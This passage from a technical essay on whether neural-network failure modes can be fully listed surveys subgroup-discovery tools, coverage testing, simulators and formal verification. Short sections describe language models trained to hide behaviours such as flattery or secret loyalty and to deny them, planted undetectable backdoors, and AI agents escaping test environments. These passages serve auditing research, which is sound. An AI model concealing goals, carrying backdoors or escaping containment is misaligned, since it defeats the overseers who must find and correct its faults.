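The number of possible images is, on its own, weak evidence that a list of failure modes can't be shown to be complete. A pressure sensor can meet infinitely many different pressures, yet four rows of a failure-mode table cover the ways it can fail. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs, and nobody tests them all, because the rule for addition covers them. Nearly all of the possible images are also coloured static that would never come from a real street.

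The size of *X* becomes a problem when the inputs do not fall into groups that the component treats alike. Because of the sensor's physics, nearby pressures produce similar errors, so if it reads 5% high at 80 bar, it will not suddenly be right at 80.1 bar. A network's inputs cannot be assumed to group this way, because adversarial examples show that two images that look identical can get opposite answers.

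The contents of *X* are also hard to specify. Abrecht and colleagues, who work on automated driving at Bosch, point out that engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, signs and road users, then add weather, lighting, colours and textures, but at some level of detail the combinations become practically endless. Engineers therefore define the operating domain only coarsely, in words. A description such as "built-up areas, in daylight or street lighting" covers everything that people wear, carry, push or ride there. What the domain contains also changes with the seasons, fashion and new technology, so a team that finished its list before rental scooters appeared on pavements would have had to reopen it.

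No one can list everything that might happen around the pressure sensor either, since a mechanic may, for example, fill the brakes with the wrong fluid. But the outside world can affect the sensor only through a few physical quantities, such as pressure, temperature, vibration and supply voltage, whereas the camera takes in whatever is in front of it.

Systems without neural networks also face open operating domains, as Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise in a car without a malfunction, already calls for makers of automated driving systems to show that the risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and to keep watching for new ones once the cars are on the road. A hand-programmed pedestrian detector would encounter the same scooters. Some operating domains are nearly closed, such as that of a camera fixed above a conveyor belt in a hall with constant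 lighting, where little that is new appears.

The missing specification is therefore the most serious of the three problems. Better tools might let engineers read *f*, and a narrower operating domain would shrink *X*, but neither would supply *S*.

### How the York group tried to solve it

The argument is at least 25 years old. Nabney and colleagues, whom Kurd and Kelly cite with the date 2000, already held that developers of a neural network cannot write a precise functional specification at the start, and that any assessment has to be statistical. They thought the second point might even be an advantage, because safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, a British safety regulator, published a review of neural networks in safety-related industry. Kurd and Kelly cited it two years later and observed that networks were still confined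 to giving advice, since nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for them. They proposed four criteria for a network that does more than advise:

- It maps inputs to outputs correctly, either for the whole desired function or for a part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even if it goes on learning.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

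Adversarial examples are a fair test of these criteria because researchers did not describe them in image networks until ten years later. Kurd and Kelly define a fault in the input as an input that lies outside the specified set. A street photograph in which someone has shifted each pixel by a step or two is inside that set, whether the set is every grid of valid brightness values or only pictures of streets. Narrowing the set to images very close to the training images would not help, because an altered copy of a training image is closer to the training data than almost any new photograph from the road. The criterion about input faults would therefore not have covered this failure.

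The criteria about correct mapping and hazardous outputs do apply to adversarial examples, since the network gives a wrong and possibly dangerous answer to an acceptable picture. An assessor given an adversarial example in 2003 would have had grounds to reject the network, but little reason to look for one. The nearest hint of such examples is in a longer version of the criteria that the York group published later, which lists sudden jumps in the output over a series of inputs as a failure mode.

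The group's own solution, from 2004, was to build a different kind of network, one that engineers can read as a set of rules. As an invented example, one rule might be "if the load is high and the engine is cold, inject about 12 milligrams of fuel". In the usual form of such designs, rule *i* applies to input *x* to a degree *μ*ᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1 and proposes an output *s*ᵢ, and the network returns the weighted average:

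*y*(*x*) = Σᵢ *μ*ᵢ(*x*)·*s*ᵢ / Σᵢ *μ*ᵢ(*x*)

Training adjusts the rules only within limits that the engineers derived from a hazard analysis. The parts of this network have interpretable failure modes. A rule can propose too much fuel or apply in the wrong range, or the rules can leave a region uncovered. Because *y* is an average of the *s*ᵢ, it also never lies outside their range. If every *s*ᵢ is below 20 milligrams, *y* is below 20 milligrams for every input that at least one rule covers, including untested inputs. The group was also willing to certify a network that performs only part of the desired function, provided that part is safe.

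Kurd and Kelly had warned that constraints of this kind could reduce performance, and for the camera network they would be impractical. Even if each brightness value had only two levels, "dark" and "bright", a full grid of rules would have 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ entries, a number with more than 45,000 digits. A smaller set of rules would still be about individual pixels, and no engineer can judge whether a rule about a single pixel is dangerous. The York design works when each input already means something to the people who analyse it, as load and temperature do.

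Sixteen years after the four criteria, Hessami and Sutherland (2019) wrote in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that proving such systems acceptably safe was still "considered impossible in the current state of the art". Their main reason was that nobody can show how a network reaches its conclusion, a problem that better tools might one day ease. At the Bristol symposium where that paper appeared, a British working group released *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019). The group described its objectives as necessary but not sufficient, though this is partly because it had finished only one of three planned levels.

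### What the published lists offer

Several teams have published lists anyway. To test them on one failure, suppose the camera network misses a wheelchair user crossing the road at dusk.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, sort hazardous outputs into four modes by whether they are accurate and whether they are expected. An output is accurate if its error stays within a set bound, and expected if the network is performing as it did when the team validated it. The missed wheelchair user is "expected with error" if validation had already shown poor results for wheelchairs and "unexpected with error" if it had not, so the same miss can change category depending on what the team knew.

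The two failure modes in which the network's output is accurate are the more original part, because an ordinary table of failures would leave them out. In one of the paper's examples, a network correctly measures the distance to lane markings, but roadworkers have removed those markings and the car should be following others. In the braking system, the network might correctly mark a person on a footbridge, but the decision unit treats everyone as being at road level, so the car brakes hard when nobody is in its path.

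Two yes-or-no questions have only four possible combinations of answers, yet Smith and colleagues say that they do not intend their modes to be complete. Their caution is reasonable, because "accurate" needs a correct answer to compare with and they mention situations that have none. In those situations, the lack of a specification is a problem again. They also leave out hazards that arise when several components interact.

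Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen safety concerns, which are sources of failure rather than failures themselves. They fall into four groups: the open world, the data, the network itself, and its evaluation. An earlier version from 2020 had nine. The revision kept six of those, expanded the other three into six, and added two, one about side effects of choices made in training and one about the gaps between what people intend, specify and build. The wheelchair user falls under several concerns, including biased data and rare cases, and the paper uses wheelchair users as its example of an imbalance on the street that carries over into the data. An engineer can learn from the paper to measure results for rare groups separately, but it also states that testing has the same limits as specification and will not uncover every undesirable property.

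*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) contains the most recent list. It keeps the layout of an FMEA, with twelve failure modes and columns for causes, warning signs and controls, but gives no failure rates. Most rows cover language models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Three fit a camera network reasonably well: drift in the inputs, brittleness under small changes, and misplaced confidence. For drift, the suggested warning signs include rising errors on a fixed set of test cases, and the controls include targeted re-evaluation. None of the three quite fits the case of the wheelchair user, because wheelchair users were always on the streets but were rare in the training images.

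The last row of that table covers AI agents that get out of a test environment and affect real systems. Pan and colleagues cite such incidents from 2026. An analyst could have thought of this failure earlier, but this list also seems to grow after something has gone wrong.

| List | Entries | Where the missed wheelchair user goes | Help for a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 4 | With error, expected or not | Check known hazards, and monitor the car for the rest |
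| Abrecht and colleagues | 14 | Several concerns, including data bias and rare cases | Measure rare groups separately |
| Pan and colleagues | 12 | No close match; drift is nearest | Watch for changes in the inputs |
| A row from the engineer's own table | 1 | "Misses wheelchair users at dusk" | Photograph wheelchair users at dusk |

By the formula for completeness, a single mode that contains all of *X* is always complete, but it is useless. Splitting it with a yes-or-no question keeps the list complete, but the two questions that Smith and colleagues ask don't help anyone decide which pictures to take. An entry such as "misses wheelchair users at dusk" does help, but no number of such entries can guarantee that the list is complete.

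Splitting the situations more finely can give the engineer a complete list of situations, but not a complete list of the ways the network fails in them. The engineer could choose 5 kinds of lighting, 10 postures, 10 kinds of clothing, 8 degrees of concealment and 20 backgrounds, including an "other" category for each. The resulting 80,000 combinations would cover every picture of a person, and a tester could use them to decide what to photograph. But a pass on a few pictures from one combination is little evidence that the network will pass on the rest, unless it treats them all alike. It may be reacting to something other than those five features, such as the chest drain in the X-rays or the ink marks around the skin lesions.

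### Ordinary software has no complete list either

A developer could fairly object that this holds networks to a standard other software does not meet, since nobody has a complete list of failure modes for a flight control program. Nabney and colleagues made a similar point about control engineering. Designers prove mathematically that a controller is stable for a simplified model of the machine, then leave a wide margin because the real machine differs from the model. Nabney and colleagues wrote that practice in safety-critical systems already relies on such rules of thumb, and that some of the questions people ask about networks apply there too.

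The objection succeeds against anyone who would refuse certification only because the list of failure modes can't be shown to be complete, since ordinary software gets certified without a complete list. It also shows that the task matters more than the technology. Salay and Czarnecki observe that developers use machine learning for functions such as perception because they are hard to specify, and a hand-written program for finding pedestrians would lack a specification too. Smith and colleagues say that their failure modes would apply to any software whose outputs are hard to specify in advance.

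Ordinary software has no complete list of failure modes either, but a reviewer can read its source code and work out what the program will do in a case that nobody has tried. Nabney and colleagues compare the program that trains a network to a compiler, which turns readable source code into machine code, and the finished weights to the machine code. Nobody certifies a program by reading its machine code, so unreadable weights need not be a problem in themselves. But in this comparison the training images take the place of the source code, and a reviewer who studies all of them still can't work out what the network will do with a new picture. Compiling the same source twice should also give two programs that behave alike, whereas the networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained on the same images had different faults.

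Conventional programs and neural networks also differ in how their faults are repaired. If a flight control program mishandles a negative altitude, a programmer can find the lines responsible, change them, and trace which other functions use them. If the camera network misses people pushing bicycles, the team adds pictures of them to the training data and retrains the network. The retrained network may have new faults, so the engineer has to retest every row already checked.

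## How much testing and automated search find

Nobody can prove that the camera network's table of failures is complete, but an engineer might accept a search that finds nearly all of them. To judge whether a search does that, she has to know how many failures the network has, and she doesn't know this for a network trained in the ordinary way. Researchers therefore plant failures in networks and count how many a search finds.

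Ordinary testing, the simplest kind of search, can miss defects that lie between the test cases. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) shows this in a diagram with two such defects, where every test passes. Suppose that one pedestrian image in 100,000 shows a wheelchair user at dusk. A random set of 10,000 test images has a 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 10%, of containing at least one such image. If the set does contain one and the network misses the pedestrian, that miss may be one of several hundred, and the engineer can't tell from it alone that it belongs to a pattern.

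### Sorting the errors into groups

Subgroup discovery programs take a trained network and a set of labelled test images, and return groups of images on which the network does badly. Nobody has to specify the groups in advance. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that does this in three steps.

First, it represents each image as a list of numbers. For photographs it uses CLIP, a separate network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP produces similar lists for pictures with similar content, and for a picture and a caption that describes it.

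Second, it sorts the images into groups. Let *z*ᵢ be the list of numbers for image *i*, *y*ᵢ the correct label and *ŷ*ᵢ the network's answer. The program adjusts the groups *j* to make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) · P(*z*ᵢ | *j*) · [P(*y*ᵢ | *j*) · P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)]^γ

An image fits a group well if it looks like the others in the group and the network made the same kind of error on it. A larger γ gives more weight to the error and less to the appearance.

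Third, the program describes each group with a phrase. It averages the lists of numbers in the group and subtracts the average for the whole class, such as "person", which leaves what sets these images apart. It then picks the phrase whose list of numbers best matches the remainder. For the camera network, a group of missed pedestrians might be described as "umbrella".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted weak subgroups by making a subgroup rare in the training data, tying the correct answer to something irrelevant, or giving a subgroup more wrong labels. They judged each group that Domino returned by how many of its ten most typical members came from the planted subgroup. Domino identified 36% of the planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photographs, the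 first phrase it suggested was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

For shortcuts, a much cruder method beat Domino's grouping step. It sorted the images by correct label and the network's answer, which put all the misses in one group and all the false alarms in another. That makes sense for a case like the chest drains, where the group of misses already nearly matches the subgroup of patients without a drain.

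### Fewer finds in real photographs

A count of planted failures can mislead if the network also has failures that nobody planted. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* by making their own images and training networks to detect whether each one contained a square. To plant a blind spot, the researchers mislabelled every training image of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained networks were right about 99% of the time outside the blind spots and almost never inside them.

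The researchers made 100 such networks with one to three blind spots each, and let each discovery program return ten groups. They repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. One of those networks had to detect animals but had learned to overlook zebras. With drawn images, at least 80% of a returned group had to come from the blind spot, and the groups that met this threshold together had to cover at least 80% of the blind spot. The researchers lowered both thresholds to 50% for photographs, which are harder.

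| Program | Blind spots found, drawn images | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even PlaneSpot, the team's own program, found fewer than half of the blind spots in photographs. The programs found a smaller share when a network had more blind spots, partly because they tended to merge several into one group. Most programs did worse on narrow blind spots, such as "elephants with people", than on broad ones, such as "zebras". A camera network for street scenes probably has many more than three blind spots, and many of them will be narrow.

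The result for photographs may understate how well the programs work, because networks trained on photographs also have natural blind spots, and a program that reported one of those got no credit for it. But planting blind spots may also have made the task easier. A network can fail on almost every image in a blind spot made from wrong labels, whereas a natural blind spot may be as slight as the hip fracture network's weakness on subtle fractures. Plumb and colleagues also had known blind spots to tune the programs on, which an engineer with a real network would not have. They leave open whether natural blind spots behave like planted ones.

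### Newer programs, and the trouble with counting

Later programs score better, but usually on a different measure. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports a program that beat Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on 886 public test cases. PlaneSpot usually came last of the four there, although it had come first in Plumb and colleagues' experiments. A ranking from one set of planted failures may therefore not hold for another.

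*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of network, which first predicts whether each of a list of named concepts is present and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. For every error, the program changes one concept at a time and measures how far the answer moves. It then groups the errors by the concepts that matter most and uses those concepts to describe each group. The researchers tested it on four image collections, each with two known weak subgroups. Of the ten most typical images in the best-matching group, between 78% and 100% came from the right subgroup, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino. The program also found a weakness that nobody had planted, in which a network that adds two handwritten digits misread certain 3s as 2s.

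This method requires someone to label the concepts first. One of the collections came with 112 labels for parts of birds. An engineer using the method to discover that a network misses wheelchair users would need "wheelchair", or something closely related, on her list of concepts, and if she has thought of that, she can test for it directly.

The percentages reported by Konforti and colleagues also can't be compared with the 48% for PlaneSpot. They measure the purity of the best-matching group, which the researchers could pick only because they already knew the correct subgroups. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains why most of the field reports purity. A program may split one planted subgroup into three or merge two into one, so the share of planted subgroups it has found depends heavily on the rule for matching its groups to them.

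When nobody planted the failures in a network, it is unclear what should count as one failure. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a program that defines weak subgroups by combinations of tags, such as an object's colour and pose. When its developers repaired one subgroup, the network also improved on others that shared a tag with it, which suggests that the failures had a common cause. But Plumb and colleagues cite work in which fixing one blind spot often made others worse. The number of failure modes in a network therefore depends on how finely they are divided, and "half of the failures" has a clear meaning only in an experiment where the researchers have decided what is on the list.

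Most of these programs are designed for networks that give one answer per image, whereas the camera network draws boxes around people. *VISLIX* (2025) adapts the method by cutting out each missed object and each false alarm, with some of its surroundings, and grouping the cut-outs. In one example, the surroundings showed that some barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explained the error.

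### What people make of the groups

Before a group of twenty images can become a row in a failure table, somebody has to describe what the images have in common, and that description has to be true of the network. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computer science students, using natural errors from a network trained on COCO. Each student saw twelve groups of images, some from Domino, some from PlaneSpot and some drawn at random from the network's errors, without knowing which was which. For each group, the student wrote down a kind of image on which the network seemed to do badly.

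The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description and found enough to check 136 of the 180. They called a description correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The random errors are an important baseline, because people who simply looked through them still got about a third of their guesses right.

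The students had no good way of telling which of their descriptions were correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct only 60% of the time, about the same as descriptions in general. The programs search for errors, so they may return the few failures from a kind of image that the network usually handles well. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 90% of zebras standing near people. A program that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the network never recognises zebras near people.

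The students also disagreed. Three students saw each group, and for 75% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, at least one wrote something different from the others. An engineer using these programs therefore has to collect new images for every candidate row before she can trust it. Nobody knew the full list of failures, so the study couldn't measure how many the students overlooked.

Experts can also catalogue failure modes directly from the errors. For *ClinEdge* (2026), clinicians graded the answers of current AI systems on real patient cases, and the lead grader wrote an analysis of every failure. These analyses yielded 18 recurring failure modes. In one, the patient's history contradicts the scan, and the system misdescribes the scan to fit the history. Sorting images by appearance would probably not reveal this failure, because the scans involved need not look alike. But the catalogue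 covers only the cases that the clinicians graded.

### Covering the inside of the network

A tester can measure how much of the network her tests have exercised, instead of looking at errors. Aviation's strictest coverage criterion, which checks each condition inside a decision separately, doesn't carry over to neural networks. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) explain that the outcome depends on the function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. If that function is a smooth curve, the program contains no decisions, and a single test satisfies the criterion. If the function replaces negative sums with zero, every unit is a decision, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each unit. A network with only 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations.

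Neuron coverage is a compromise. The tester picks a threshold *t* and counts the units whose output has exceeded it on at least one test image:

coverage = (units that exceeded *t* at least once) / (all units)

A program can then alter images to activate units that earlier tests did not, much as a software tester writes new tests for lines of code that have not yet run.

In conventional software, an untested line might contain a fault, and running it gives the fault a chance to show. A unit in a network, like a single weight, can be faulty only in combination with others. Ordinary street scenes with no wheelchair users might switch on every unit in the camera network, so coverage would be 100% but the dangerous combination would remain untested. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the network's answers are right. If the program has altered an image beyond recognition, somebody has to decide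 what the correct answer is, or whether there is one.

These are arguments about what coverage can measure. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, found little to no evidence on how well existing testing and debugging tools work in practice. They had so far interviewed only four people, all academic researchers, some of whom relied on print statements, logs and scripts they had written themselves. An assessor therefore has little reason to take a high coverage figure as a sign that few failures remain. A low figure is more useful because it shows that the test images left parts of the network inactive.

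### Searching in a simulator

A simulator lets the tester create dangerous situations without endangering anyone. To test the braking system, she might describe each scene with six settings: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, where the pedestrian starts, the position of a parked van, the height of the sun and the colour of the pedestrian's clothes. Ten values for each setting give a million scenes. If each scene took a minute to compute, one computer would need almost two years to run them all.

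A search program needs far fewer runs. It gives each run a score, such as the smallest distance *d* between car and pedestrian, and looks for the settings that make *d* as small as possible. It might begin with a hundred random scenes, keep the ten with the smallest *d*, change their settings slightly, and repeat. If those ten all involve someone stepping out from behind the van, the next round will contain more such scenes. Testers can search for failures in flight the same way, with wind and the path of another aircraft as the settings and the distance between the two aircraft as the score.

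The score needs to account for collisions that no network could prevent. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres to stop, so it will hit anyone who steps out 10 metres ahead, even if the network works perfectly. Unless the tester excludes such cases, they will fill the search results.

The larger limit is realism. In a simulator, a camera network processes images of computer-drawn people, which amounts to a distribution shift. It may miss someone because the skin or shadows look artificial, or recognise a drawn person it would have missed in a real photograph. A failure in the simulator is therefore a reason to stage the same scene on a test track. A simulation without failures is weaker evidence. The search can also vary only what the simulator contains, so it cannot reveal that the network misses mobility scooters if nobody has modelled one.

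How much a simulator's lack of realism matters depends on the network's input. The attack on KataGo was found by searching in simulated games of Go, which are identical to real ones, and the weakness it exposed could be exploited just as well in real play. Cheng and colleagues studied a network for motorway driving that receives 84 numbers, including its own car's speed and data on the nearest vehicles. A simulator for that network only has to get those numbers right, while one for the camera network has to get the whole image right.

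### Reading the network

If engineers could see what a network has learned, they might find its weaknesses without waiting for an error. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, two of the subgroup programs, already do a little of this by using the numbers that the tested network computes for each image instead of CLIP's. When Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the two sources on photographs, the network's own numbers gave groups nearly 15 percentage points less pure. The gap was much smaller for shortcuts, probably because a network that relies on chest drains has to represent them somewhere.

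A network's representation is less helpful for finding failures that involve details the network has learned to disregard. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that the representation often suppresses the irregularities that cause a failure, so the affected images do not form a group. By the same reasoning, if a camera network has never learned to tell wheelchairs from other objects on the street, an engineer may find no "wheelchair" group in its representation.

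Researchers have tried more ambitious tools on language models, which are networks that produce text. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them to deny it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. When the agent could only converse with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool that wrote many different text openings for the model to continue and used only the model's output.

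Tools that read or altered the model's internal numbers did less well. On the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had been trained less strongly to deny it, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, they made hardly any difference, and one tool lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. The agent ran on a fairly small AI model, so a stronger model might make better use of the same tools.

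Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can plant faults that no efficient test will find from the network's answers alone.

Natural failures differ in that nobody has hidden them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd behaviour from language models that nobody had trained to misbehave. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misstated what a short piece of code would do. Misleading variable names caused most of these errors. When the researchers' AI agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

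The team then tested whether tools that read a model's internal numbers help predict the results of such experiments. They tried three that had helped find planted behaviours in earlier studies. A second AI agent saw the conversation and a proposed change, and judged whether the change would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but in cases where the cause did lead to the behaviour, one tool's reports included that link only 0.6% of the time. The agent could read the internal numbers but not change them, so the result doesn't rule out methods that change them.

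The experiments produced thousands of explanations, at about one or two dollars per investigation, without anyone examining the inside of a network. An engineer could study the camera network in a similar way by taking a picture in which it misses someone, replacing the wheelchair with a pushchair or brightening the sky, and checking whether the network then detects the person. But each investigation starts from behaviour that looks wrong. In the language experiments, an AI model picked out the odd answers. For the camera network, identifying a miss requires evidence from another source that there was a person in the picture.

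## What mathematical proof about a network covers

When a search finds no failures, the engineer can't tell whether there are none or whether it looked in the wrong places. Formal verification can settle some questions for good. It is a mathematical proof that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The property has this form:

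for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

A program called a verifier checks whether a network has the property that every input in a set *X* produces an output in a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. The verifier either confirms that the property holds, returns an input on which it fails (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

### A proof by hand

Suppose the braking system's decision unit were a tiny network that takes the distance *x* to the nearest person, in metres, and returns a brake demand *y*, in percent. This invented network has two units:

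*h*₁ = max(0, 30 − *x*)  *h*₂ = max(0, 10 − *x*)  *y* = 5*h*₁ − 5*h*₂

The team wants to prove that the car brakes at 70% or more for anyone within 15 metres, so *X* is every distance from 0 to 15 metres and *Y* is every braking demand of at least 70%.

A unit is "on" when it passes its sum along and "off" when it replaces a negative sum with zero. For each combination of on and off units, the network reduces to a simple formula, so the engineer can go through the combinations one by one.

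| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Distances | Brake demand | Lowest demand within 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 to 10 m | 5(30 − *x*) − 5(10 − *x*) = 100 | 100 |
| On | Off | 10 to 30 m | 150 − 5*x* | 75, at 15 m |
| Off | Off | Over 30 m | 0 | Does not occur |
| Off | On | None | – | Does not occur |

The lowest demand is 75%, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many distances up to 15 metres. If it had to hold up to 20 metres, the second row would give 150 − 100 = 50%, and *x* = 20 would be a counterexample.

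A verifier first bounds the output, which may make it unnecessary to check every case. The crudest way is to bound each unit separately. Within 15 metres, *h*₁ is at least 15 and *h*₂ is at most 10, so *y* is at least 75 − 50 = 25. This bound is correct but too weak, because it combines the value of *h*₁ at 15 metres with that of *h*₂ at 0 metres.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a better way, which encloses each undecided unit between straight lines. The graph of *h*₂ is a line with a bend in it at 10 metres, and it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, ⅔(15 − *x*). Putting that line in place of *h*₂ gives

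*y* ≥ 5(30 − *x*) − (10/3)(15 − *x*) = 100 − (5/3)*x*

which is at least 75 for every distance up to 15 metres. This proves the property without splitting anything into cases. In a larger network the lines fit less tightly with each layer, and the bound is often too weak. The verifier then picks one undecided unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate problems, and bounds each again.

### Why the cost grows

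Each unit can be on or off, so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. A well-designed verifier skips most of them, but probably no verifier can do so for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for any of the many NP-complete problems, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

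One problem in this family is to decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable in a list satisfies a list of conditions. An engineer can turn any such logic puzzle into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the units calculate whether the conditions are met, so that one output reaches 1 only if the choice satisfies them all. A second output rules out in-between values such as 0.5. With those values excluded, the first output can reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

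That result concerns the worst case. The yearly competition for verifiers includes 100 of these puzzle networks, with up to 100 variables each, and four of the tools entered in 2026 solved them all.

### The collision avoidance networks

The best-known verified networks come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified flight hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

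Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and tried to prove them. Each time listed below is the total for all the networks in that row, excluding attempts that timed out.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear" scores well | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
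| Other aircraft straight ahead: never "clear" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 |
| Large height difference: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large height difference, last advice "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| Consistent advice in one region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved | 89 |

The total computing time was about ten days. The verifier never came close to the worst case, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

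The 35 violations were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they can rank "clear" last for a distant aircraft if they have just advised a turn. Here the researchers had written the wrong property. The violation after "weak left" was a real fault, where the network's output differed from the lookup table's, but simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. So the exercise revealed no dangerous behaviour that was new to the developers, though it did produce proofs, which simulation could not have supplied.

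### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three of the tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Solving a problem means either proving the property or finding a counterexample, and these tools proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47.

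| Networks | Weights | Inputs covered by one problem | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers for nine standard control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits, described by 2 to 6 numbers | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range for each of 5 flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Road sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | One photo with small changes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
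| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | One photo with small changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | One photo with small changes | 18 of 18, all proofs |

The competition also has a network that draws boxes around objects, like the camera network. It is a simplified version of a well-known detector called YOLO and takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The best tool proved in 66 of 72 problems that the network still finds the object with at least one box when the pixels change within a set limit.

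The difficulty of a verification problem depends on both the size of the network and how far the inputs may vary. The worst case becomes intractable as networks grow, but if a photo changes only slightly, most units stay on or stay off throughout, and few cases remain to check. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, say that exact verification is intractable beyond a few thousand units. As a claim about size alone, that doesn't fit the results for VGG16. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, are closer when they describe the methods as limited either in the number of units or in the number of inputs that may vary. Their description is now slightly too strict, since some of the VGG16 problems let all 150,528 brightness values vary. But nobody in the competition proved anything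 about VGG16 that holds for photographs in general.

### Proving only what somebody wrote down

The proof about the tiny braking network covers distances up to 15 metres, so it would still be valid if a fault made the network release the brakes at 16 metres. The ten ACAS Xu properties likewise rule out ten kinds of bad advice, but not any other kind that nobody thought to write down. An engineer who turns to proof because a list of failures is incomplete must therefore rely on a list of properties that may be incomplete too.

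A list of properties is still better than a failure table, because a property states what must never happen without having to describe when the network goes wrong. A proof that the network never outputs "clear" when the other aircraft is straight ahead rules out every such failure within the range the property covers, including failures caused by combinations of speeds that no engineer would have thought to test. A few broad properties can therefore replace many rows of the table.

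The proof also covers only the network's advice, not the aircraft's motion. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. Some of the newer competition problems include the machine's motion. One set combines a network that steers a drone with a second small network trained to imitate how the drone moves, and the task is to prove that the flight stays stable. How well such a proof applies to the real drone depends on how accurately the second network imitates it.

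For the camera network, the property that matters is that the output marks the person in every image with a person in the car's path. Nobody can define that set of images, *X*, in terms of pixels, so most proofs about image networks establish a much narrower property called local robustness.

### One photograph at a time

A network is locally robust at an image if its answer stays correct for every image that differs from it by no more than ε at any pixel:

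for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel *i*, *f*(*x*′) is the correct label of *x*

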